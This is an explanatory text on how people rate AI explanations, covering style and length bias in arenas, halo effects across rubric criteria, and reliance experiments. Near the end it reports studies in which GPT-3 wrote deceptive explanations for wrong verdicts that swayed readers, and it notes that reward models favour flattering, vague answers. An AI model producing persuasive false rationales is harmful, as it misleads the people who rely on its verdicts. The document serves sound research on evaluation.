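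Whether style should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures whether the reasoning is correct, rewriting an explanation without changing its claims shouldn't change the conclusion drawn from the score, and any effect of style is bias. If it measures how easily customers can follow the explanation, style is part of what the designer wants to measure.

Smoother writing may feel easier to follow without improving understanding. To test this, researchers can give some readers a plain version of an explanation and others a polished one, then set both groups a task, such as finding the false step or predicting how the model would answer a similar question. The polish has real value for that task if readers of the polished version do better at it, but not if they only give higher ratings.

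*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the length of AI explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing answers with and without an explanation. Adding an explanation tended to raise people's ratings of the response whether the answer was right or wrong, and it made them more likely to adopt wrong answers.

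Length is also weaker evidence of ability in an AI model than in a student. The students in the essay study had 30 minutes to write in a foreign language, so writing a long essay took some ability. An AI model can write 500 words about as easily as 100.

### Confident and heavily formatted AI answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how the confidence of an answer affects raters. They gave several AI models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers, and Hosking and colleagues checked a subset themselves.

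The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer when they checked the answers themselves. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68.

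This study used early models such as Llama 2, and the researchers were checking answers against their own hypothesis. But readers make the mistake it describes, and better models don't necessarily prevent it. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites psychology research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. It also reports that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals relied on rating scales to assess whether AI text was factually correct and complete.

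More recent work shows that raters don't all react to polish in the same way. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the AI versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but on trustworthiness some clearly favoured the human texts and others the AI versions.

The largest bodies of evidence come from arenas, websites where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for which model wrote each answer and for the answer's other measured features, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in bold text between the two answers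 went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are small in a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance.

The figure for bold text was 29% before accounting for which model wrote the answer. Much of the raw relationship between bold text and winning therefore arose because some models both used more bold text and won more often.

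The relationship also weakened in longer conversations. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds when people voted after one question, and 3% higher odds when they had asked at least one follow-up question. Engaging with an answer may make people less influenced by formatting, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In Huang, Wang and colleagues' *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents trained chatbots, and people then compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The better chatbots may also have written longer answers, so length alone may not explain this result.

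### What style adjustment does to a leaderboard

An arena usually turns votes into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use. Style adjustment adds a term for presentation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + γd)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the strengths of the two AI models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight voters give that difference. The strengths and γ are estimated together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ will be positive, and a model that wins partly because its answers are long will get a lower r than it would if style were ignored.

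Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this method to the best-known arena in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They adjusted for length, headers, lists and bold text. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

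After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking has been the arena's default view since May 2025. Chen, Chiang and Li later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

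The weights can differ a lot from one group of voters to another. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and the other features hardly mattered. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues analysed, lists and bold text had larger weights than length. In the second round, length had the largest weight and bold text had almost none. An auditor should estimate the weights from the raters who will do the work rather than copy them from a public leaderboard.

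When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted a ranking of 116 models for formatting, length and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places. But in *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers choose between code suggestions, adjusting for length and response time barely changed which models were in the top, middle and bottom groups.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. If strong models write longer answers because their answers are more complete, the formula treats some of that completeness as style and removes the credit for it, which is a serious problem for anyone rating explanations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

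Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brought the ranking closer to measured ability by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. Adjusting for formatting gave 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and adjusting for everything gave 0.64. The results show no sign that adjustment helped. But benchmarks don't measure everything people want from an answer, so the adjusted ranking could still be better in other ways.

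Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also point out that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

### A two-by-two test

A designer can run that experiment with pairs of explanations that are either sound or flawed, each in plain and polished style. For the canoe question, the four versions of the crucial step might read as follows (the wording is invented):

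| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The canoe floats higher now, so it pushes aside less water. That matters more than the rock does. | Relieved of its load, the canoe rides higher and displaces less water, a reduction that outweighs the volume of the submerged rock. |
| Flawed | The canoe floats higher now, but it's still in the pool, so that makes no difference. | Relieved of its load, the canoe rides higher, but because it remains in the pool, its effect on the water level does not change. |

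The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect sound explanations that are typical of what raters will see, and have an expert write a flawed version of each with one false step. The false steps should resemble mistakes that AI systems really make.
2. Write a plain and a polished version of each. The two must make the same claims with the same degree of certainty, unless confidence is the feature being tested. Ask a second expert to check this.
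3. Have separate people judge which versions are better written, as the writing experts did for Feld and colleagues. If they see no difference, the polish was too weak to test anything.
4. Mix the explanations unmarked into the raters' ordinary work. Each rater should see only one version of any explanation, and an equal number of each of the four kinds.
5. Calculate the average effect of content and the average effect of style, and report both together with their ratio.

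Suppose that raters score correctness of reasoning from 1 to 5 and that these invented averages come out:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Flawed | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Effect of sound content | 1.0 | 0.6 | |

The average effect of content is (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8, and the average effect of style is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. Polished writing therefore affects ratings three quarters as much as correct reasoning does (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75), though it should have no effect when raters are judging correctness.

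Polish also raises ratings of flawed explanations more than ratings of sound ones, shrinking the gap between them from 1.0 to 0.6. This means polish makes the false step harder for raters to notice, or at least makes them penalize it less.

A sound but plain explanation scores 3.6 here, and a flawed but polished one scores 3.4. The difference between these two scores, here 0.2, always equals the content effect minus the style effect. Rezaei and Lovorn's design allowed only this comparison, and separating the two effects requires the other two cells. If the content effect is positive and the ratio of the style effect to the content effect is above 1, a flawed explanation can outscore a sound one on style alone.

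The designer also needs to know how precise the ratio is. With 40 explanations in four versions each and three raters per version, the test takes 480 ratings. If single scores have an error variance of 0.70, as in the invented pilot, each effect has a standard error of √(0.70 / 120), or about 0.08, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1. The true uncertainty is larger, because polish probably helps some explanations more than others. The designer can allow for this by calculating the effects for each explanation separately and measuring how much they vary.

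The ratio depends on how serious the flaws are and how heavily the writing is polished, so two ratios are comparable only if the tests used similar texts. The ratio is also meaningless when raters can't detect the flaws. Undergraduates might well give the flawed canoe explanation the higher score, which would make the content effect negative. Failing to detect flaws is a bigger problem than fluency bias, and it would show up in the content effect even if the style effect were zero.

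For preference comparisons, the designer can show raters some pairs that differ only in style and others that differ only in content. Suppose raters choose the polished version 65% of the time and the sound version 75% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 for polish and ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 for soundness, so the effect of polish is 0.56 times that of soundness. If the two effects add on this scale, raters would choose a sound but plain explanation over a flawed but polished one about 62% of the time.

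The same pairs can test a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict preferences were biased toward long, structured, jargon-filled, vague and flattering answers, and that their scores for such answers often didn't match people's preferences. So even if style has little effect on human ratings, it may still have a large effect on a model trained on them.

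### Choosing a remedy

Graham and colleagues note that researchers often type out students' papers and correct the errors before marking, but that this is expensive. The closest equivalent for AI explanations is to rewrite them all in a common style. An AI model can do this cheaply, but it might change what the explanations claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, for example by turning a tentative finding into a definite one. A model might also repair a false step without marking the change. A designer can check for changes in certainty by using the study's method of showing people the original and the rewrite side by side and asking which makes the claim more confidently.

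Even a perfect rewrite removes any credit for clear writing. That is appropriate when raters score correctness, but not when they score how well the explanation serves its readers, because those readers will see the original.

A length limit takes less work and leaves the wording alone, but it doesn't prevent a model from being overconfident or using too much bold text. It can also force a model to leave out steps that a reader needs. The second round of *RSI Arena* shows how hard it is to choose the limit. One agent used people's votes to retrain its chatbot, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's rating rose by far more than any other's, even after adjustment for style. An answer of 61 tokens is often too short to explain much, so some of that growth was probably a real improvement. One way to choose a limit is to have experts write the shortest complete explanation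 for a sample of questions, then set the limit somewhat above the length of those explanations.

An auditor can apply statistical adjustment after the ratings are in, without changing the texts. But it needs many ratings and corrects only for measured features. It also works better for ranking AI systems than for correcting the score of a single explanation. In the invented example, subtracting the average style effect of 0.6 from the score of every polished explanation would leave the flawed ones 0.2 points above their plain versions and the sound ones 0.2 points below theirs.

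If possible, the weight for an adjustment should come from a two-by-two test, because matching the content separates the effect of length from the effect of whatever else longer answers contain. Votes on ordinary answers mix these effects. Li and colleagues say they hope to run randomized trials for this reason.

Teaching raters about the problem may also help. Graham and colleagues describe one experiment in which scorers learned about the research on presentation effects, practised noticing them and kept a mental count of errors as they read. The effect of presentation on their scores fell to 0.03 standard deviations. Ordinary rubric training had not removed the effect in any of the studies they reviewed. The special training may not transfer to AI explanations, where the distraction is smooth writing and there may be no surface errors to count.

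Repeating the two-by-two test after applying any remedy will show whether it also reduces the content effect. If rewriting reduces the style effect from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves the content effect at 0.8, it works. If the content effect also falls to 0.3, the rewriting has probably corrected or obscured some of the false steps, and raters would judge better from the original text.

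## Testing whether separate scores are really separate

Many rating forms ask for several scores for each explanation, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. The halo effect can make these scores less separate than they look, and researchers can measure it in several ways.

### Thorndike's cadets

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem and named it the halo effect in his 1920 paper *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook from the 1920s, reports some of his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an army rating scale, and the ratings for intelligence correlated with those for character at 0.64, leadership at 0.58 and physique at 0.51. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated with flying ability at an average of 0.67.

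Intelligent people may well make better leaders, but a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique is hard to believe. The real correlation would have to be even higher, because random errors in ratings usually weaken correlations. If each rating had a reliability of 0.70 and the errors were unrelated, the real correlation would be 0.51 / 0.70 = 0.73. More likely, the judge formed a general opinion of each cadet, and it influenced every rating.

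### True and illusory halo

Scores for different criteria can also be similar because the criteria really are related, which isn't a rating error. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, call this true halo, and they use "illusory halo" for similarity that comes from rater bias.

The canoe rationale doesn't mention that a canoe that floats higher displaces less water. This makes it both incomplete and inaccurate, so a careful rater would give it low scores for both. Every sentence is easy to follow, however, so if the rater also gave it a low score for clarity, that would be illusory halo.

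Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that studies defined "halo" differently and measured it with different statistics. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe two common statistics, the average correlation between criteria and the spread of the scores that one person's work receives. Neither can separate the two kinds of halo. For example, a correlation of 0.8 between accuracy and completeness might only mean that explanations with missing steps tend to be wrong.

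### Changing one quality and watching the others

The most direct test is an experiment, such as *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021), which asked 51 trainee teachers to score four essays by school students learning English. Each essay had two versions, one with about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. Every trainee scored two essays with few errors and two with many, first giving an overall score and then scoring seven criteria from 1 to 4.

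In a second experiment, 66 trainees scored the same essays. Before they started, 30 of them, chosen at random, read a sentence warning that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read only a request to be balanced and fair. This is how far the extra errors lowered the average scores:

| Criterion | First experiment | Second experiment, no warning | Second experiment, warning |
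|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Grammar | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Task completion | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Support of arguments | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Two column headings in the published results of the second experiment appear to be swapped. The figures above correct for this, because otherwise the group averages don't match.

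Only the scores for spelling and punctuation should have fallen. The drops for grammar and vocabulary are the least convincing evidence of halo, since a missing full stop can look like a grammar mistake and a misspelled word can look like a poor grasp of vocabulary. The lower scores for supporting arguments are harder to justify, because the arguments were identical. Giving an overall score first may have made the halo worse by committing trainees to a general opinion of the essay.

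In the first experiment, the drop in scores for the introduction and conclusion was small enough to be due to chance. Jansen and colleagues suggest that this criterion was less susceptible to the halo effect because trainees had to look at only two parts of the essay. But the unwarned trainees in the second experiment lowered their scores for it by half a point, so this explanation is doubtful.

The warning significantly reduced the halo on three of the six criteria that spelling should not affect (support of arguments, vocabulary and task completion). Across all six, the extra errors lowered scores by an average of 0.35 points with the warning and 0.61 without it. However, the average drop was only 0.33 in the first experiment, where nobody received a warning. The randomized comparison between 0.35 and 0.61 is fairer, but the two unwarned groups differed by as much as the warning seemed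 to achieve, so its real benefit could be much smaller.

A designer can run the same kind of test on AI explanations by asking raters to score the four versions from the two-by-two test for clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. A false step in an otherwise identical explanation shouldn't lower its clarity score. But it's hard to make edits that change only one quality. For example, deleting a step to make an explanation less complete may also make it harder to follow.

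### Comparing the same rater with different raters

Researchers can also estimate halo without editing any texts if at least two people score the same explanations. In this invented example, two raters score six explanations from 1 to 5. They check completeness against a list of required steps, so they agree on the completeness scores.

| Explanation | Rater 1: accuracy | Rater 1: clarity | Rater 1: completeness | Rater 2: accuracy | Rater 2: clarity | Rater 2: completeness |
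|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every column contains two 4s, two 3s and two 2s, so the correlations are easy to work out. For each explanation, multiply the two scores' distances from 3, then add up the results and divide by 4. For rater 1's accuracy and clarity, the products are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the correlation is 3 / 4 = 0.75. For rater 1's accuracy and rater 2's clarity, they are 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, and the correlation is 1 / 4 = 0.25. Doing this for every pair gives:

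| Pair of criteria | Same rater | Different raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and clarity | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a rater's errors on one criterion were unrelated to their errors on another, the first two columns would be about equal, because random errors would weaken both correlations to the same extent. The difference of 0.50 for accuracy and clarity therefore suggests illusory halo. Accuracy and completeness are also correlated, but just as strongly between raters as within one rater's scores, so there is no sign that the correlation comes from individual raters' impressions.

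Six explanations are far too few for a real test, because a correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.9. With 200 explanations, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.38. If raters in a crossed pilot score several criteria, this comparison needs no extra ratings.

A stricter test gives each criterion its own raters. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers had six groups of raters score the same student essays. Four groups each scored a different criterion, a fifth scored several criteria, and a sixth gave a single overall score. They found evidence of illusory halo when one rater scored several criteria, and that the scores reflected at most two separate qualities.

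Kim (2020) reports a similar contrast for 30 essays by learners of English. Four experienced teachers scored one criterion at a time, with at least a week between criteria. Their scores for content, organization, vocabulary and language use had correlations that ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged 0.39. Eleven newly trained raters scored each essay on all four criteria in a row, and their scores had an average correlation between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the order of the criteria. Content and organization correlated at 0.61 for the teachers and up to 0.90 for the new raters.

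Scoring one criterion at a time probably contributed to the difference, but the teachers' experience may have contributed too. Separating these effects would require some new raters to score one criterion at a time and some experienced teachers to score all four together.

### Examining residuals

Another approach uses a rating model, such as the many-facet Rasch model, to predict each score. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a rater's residuals for accuracy and clarity tend to rise and fall together from text to text, one impression is probably affecting both scores.

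The invented table allows a simple version of this test, with the two raters' average score for each explanation and criterion as the prediction. Rater 1 scores explanations B and C half a point above the average on both accuracy and clarity, and D and E half a point below it on both. The residuals for the two criteria are identical, so their correlation is 1.

The standard Rasch model gives each text a single level of quality, which complicates a test for halo. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits such a model to eight people's scores for the coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Even perfect raters should score a fluent summary that contradicts its article higher than the model predicts for fluency and lower for consistency. To test for halo, an analyst would first subtract the raters' average residual for each summary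 and criterion, leaving only each rater's difference from that average. The analyst would also have to keep the signs of the residuals, whereas the study uses only their size to find summaries that are hard to judge.

Some Rasch statistics measure whether raters give the criteria different average scores, which can happen even when the scores rise and fall together. Kim's new raters reliably gave the four criteria different averages, which counts as evidence against a serious halo in the group. But a rater who always scores vocabulary exactly one point above organization also gives them different averages, and the two scores have a correlation of 1.

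Rasch models can also help find individual raters with a strong halo. *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment* reports signs of it in only one of five specially trained raters. Jin and Chiu's model sorts raters into those with and without illusory halo. In simulations, it did so accurately when each rater had scored enough people's work. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the time raters take as another source of information.

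As with other shared biases, residuals and comparisons between raters cannot detect a halo that all raters share, because it looks like true halo. Detecting it requires changing the text, as Jansen and colleagues did.

### How the form affects the scores

The form's layout may also lead raters to give similar scores. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large testing program in which raters scored stories with a grid rubric, and found that the grid itself produced patterns researchers would usually interpret as halo. A grid may encourage raters to decide that a text is "a level 3" and then choose level 3 in every row.

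The order of the criteria affects how raters use a rubric. Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, trained 31 new raters on a rubric with five columns: content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. Half started with this order and half with the reverse. Everyone scored the same 20 essays, then scored them again about five weeks later with the other order, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

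Raters mostly read the columns from left to right, and they sometimes scored a criterion without looking at its description. In one group, raters skipped the description of mechanics an average of about 2.1 times per session when it was the last column and 0.5 times when it was the first. In the other group, the averages were 3.6 and 2.1. Position also affected how much of the descriptions raters remembered and which criteria they considered important, although both groups consistently ranked organization as most important.

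The evidence that position changed the scores was much weaker. When both groups used the standard rubric, raters who had learned it first, with mechanics last, scored mechanics 0.27 logits more leniently than raters who had started with the reversed version. A difference of that size would raise a 50% chance of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores to about 57%. But this was the only significant result among 20 comparisons of the two groups' severity on individual criteria, and about one would be expected by chance.

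Kim tested whether the order of the criteria affects halo. Reversing the criteria made little difference, and showing them in random order lowered the average correlation only from 0.76 in the standard order to 0.74. Randomizing the order is still worthwhile on a computer because it takes almost no effort and prevents the same criterion from always coming last.

### What the remedies cost

Scoring one criterion at a time is an old remedy. *Procedures in employment psychology* recommends rating everyone on one ability before going on to the next. The main drawback is that raters must reread each explanation. If an explanation takes three minutes to read and each score takes another half minute, three scores take 4.5 minutes in one pass and 10.5 minutes in three. For the same money, a designer could have more than twice as many raters score everything in one pass. The extra raters would average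 out impressions peculiar to one person, so separate passes make the most sense when the aim is to compare an explanation's strengths and weaknesses. Waiting a week between passes, as Kim's teachers did, also delays the results.

*Using different raters for different criteria* requires the same amount of reading but no waiting. It also lets the designer choose suitable raters for each criterion. For example, physics teachers can judge the accuracy of the canoe rationale while undergraduates judge its clarity. But recruiting and training separate groups takes more work, and each criterion still needs enough raters of its own. The teachers will also see how well the rationale is written, so its style may still affect their accuracy scores.

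*Scoring accuracy before seeing the style* addresses this problem. The designer can give raters a plain list of the explanation's claims, have them score its accuracy, lock that score and only then show them the original text. Putting accuracy first on the form isn't enough, because the rater has already read the text by then. Somebody has to write the list, and somebody else has to check that it neither corrects a false step nor leaves one out. The list also hides any confusion caused by the original wording.

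*Requiring evidence for each score* makes raters look for something specific. A rater might have to quote the false sentence to lower an accuracy score, or name the missing step to lower a completeness score. This takes extra time, and it can produce a new bias if only low scores need evidence, because a rater in a hurry can avoid the work by giving a 5. The form should therefore ask for evidence for high scores too, such as which step the rater considered most likely to be wrong and how they checked it.

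A warning like the one Jansen and colleagues used takes only one sentence, so it is worth including even though its benefit is uncertain. The designer can test this or any other remedy by comparing same-rater and different-rater correlations before and after applying it. If both fall, the raters may simply have become less reliable, and the designer should check whether they still agree about each criterion.

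### When one overall score is better

If people will use the ratings only to choose the better explanation, separate scores may not be worth the effort. Halo matters less in this case because the choice depends on the overall impression. A 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer found only a weak relationship between halo and the accuracy of ratings. A single score also makes sense when different raters' scores for two criteria correlate almost as strongly as their scores for the same criterion. The raters are then probably not distinguishing between the criteria, or the explanations don't differ enough for the distinction to matter.

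Averaging several scores from one rater can also make the result look more reliable than it is. Suppose a rater gives three scores, each with an error variance of 0.60. If the errors were independent, the average would have an error variance of 0.20. If the halo effect makes the errors correlate at 0.80, the variance of the average error is 0.60 × (1 + 2 × 0.80) / 3 = 0.52, only slightly better than the 0.60 of a single score. Having one person score three criteria is therefore a poor substitute for having three raters.

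An overall score lets each rater decide how much accuracy counts, which is a serious drawback for AI explanations. One rater may fail the canoe rationale for its false step, while another forgives the step because the rest is clear. When a false step would have serious consequences, the form should have a separate question about accuracy. Clarity and completeness can then share one score if raters in the pilot can't tell them apart. If the designer also wants an overall score, it should probably come last, so that raters judge accuracy before they commit to a verdict.

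## Checking ratings against known errors and known reasons

Even ratings that are consistent, free of fluency bias and given separately for each criterion could miss many bad explanations. A designer can measure how many by giving raters explanations with known faults. Some contain an error that an expert has confirmed. Others misreport how the model reached its answer, which the designer knows because they arranged the real reason.

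### Hit rates and false alarm rates

Suppose that raters either approve or reject each explanation. The hit rate is the share of flawed explanations they reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound explanations they reject. In this invented example, two groups read the same 20 flawed explanations and 80 sound ones:

| Raters | Flawed, rejected | Sound, rejected | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Approval |
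|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Guessing | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Both groups approve 80% of the explanations, although the second rejected one in five at random. If b is the share of explanations that are flawed, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then average approval is

(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − H)

A rise in approval is therefore ambiguous. With the careful raters, approval would rise from 80% to 86% if a new system wrote fewer flawed explanations (12% instead of 20%), or if it wrote just as many but with flaws that were harder to spot, so that the hit rate fell from 80% to 50%.

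Raters who become more lenient have fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. To separate leniency from the ability to tell good from bad, psychologists use

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful group has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and the guessing group has a d′ of 0. For scores from 1 to 5, a designer can instead calculate how often a randomly chosen sound explanation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%.

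### Rationales in a screening experiment

The same two rates apply when people use an explanation to decide whether to accept an AI's verdict. Overriding a wrong verdict is a hit, and overriding a right one is a false alarm.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals for a health competition run by MIT Solve, an organization that funds social ventures. They made 3,002 decisions about which proposals should go on to the next round. The screeners were 72 staff members and reviewers and 156 students and recent graduates. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, or with the verdict and a written rationale.

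An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, gives these figures:

| | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's verdict | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed the proposal | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The AI passed 42% of the proposals. Its rationales had the most influence when it rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. People without AI rejected 24% of these proposals. Seeing the AI's verdict raised this by 20 percentage points, and seeing both the verdict and the rationale raised it by 32. On factual matters, such as whether a prototype existed, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were influenced as much as everyone else.

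The researchers measured decision quality against independent expert judgments, but their accounts of the result differ. In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues report that people made better decisions with the AI's verdict than with no AI, whether or not the verdict came with a rationale. The abstract of a November 2026 talk, published by the research network TECHNIS, reports an improvement only for the verdict alone. In both accounts, adding rationales made people comply more but didn't improve their decisions over the verdict alone. According to the later abstract, people with rationales were especially likely to follow the AI's rejections, so they turned down more good proposals, and they overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes.

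*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold rationales. A scheme for rating explanations can't do that, but it can include a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer. Without that group, the rationales in this experiment could have looked like a success, because people who saw them agreed with the AI far more often than people working without AI.

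The expert benchmark is a weakness because nobody knows which of the 48 proposals would have succeeded, so the AI may sometimes have been right when the experts were wrong. The screeners also had a timer of two and a half minutes per proposal, which left little time to check a rationale against a long application.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) avoided the benchmark problem by using records with known outcomes. Its 320 participants judged whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

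The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests this didn't improve accuracy because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to increase reliance less than neutral ones, possibly because people found them overdone.

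The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also collected ratings, so it shows more directly how reliable they are. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot whose answers were right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

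| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rating of justification, right answers | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of justification, wrong answers | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

When answers came with an explanation but no sources, people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51. Using these ratings to find the wrong answers would have worked no better than chance. When sources were included, people rated the justifications for right answers about half a point higher, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link.

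Explanations increased agreement with right answers more than agreement with wrong ones. As a result, participants' average accuracy across right and wrong answers rose from 44.5% with the answer alone to 47.7% with an explanation. That difference may be due to chance. It also depends on the questions, which the researchers had chosen because fewer than half the people in a pilot got them right. Without explanations, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, which left a lot of room for agreement with right answers to rise.

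Participants noticed some contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, so the share is roughly half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer most of the time, 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The two sets of explanations were for different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.

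In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that GPT-3 had written to support a wrong verdict. They had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labeled the statement true or false, with or without an explanation, and about half of these labels were wrong. Participants could then revise their rating.

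The main findings come from the 589 people who rated headlines. They are the only group in the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

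Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and it is harder to interpret. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. If participants' first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would have changed them more even if both kinds were equally convincing.

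Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they were logically invalid, meaning that their claims wouldn't support their verdicts even if true. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot such arguments. This wouldn't help much with the canoe rationale, because its conclusion would follow if the floating canoe made no difference to the water level. The canoe does make a difference, but a reader needs physics to know that.

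How often people accept wrong suggestions also depends on who they are, so a hit rate measured with one kind of rater is a poor guide to the hit rate of another. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. When a wrong suggestion came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, and people with experience did so 36.9% of the time. The experienced group switched to right suggestions 51.1% of the time, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

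### Preferences and proxy tasks

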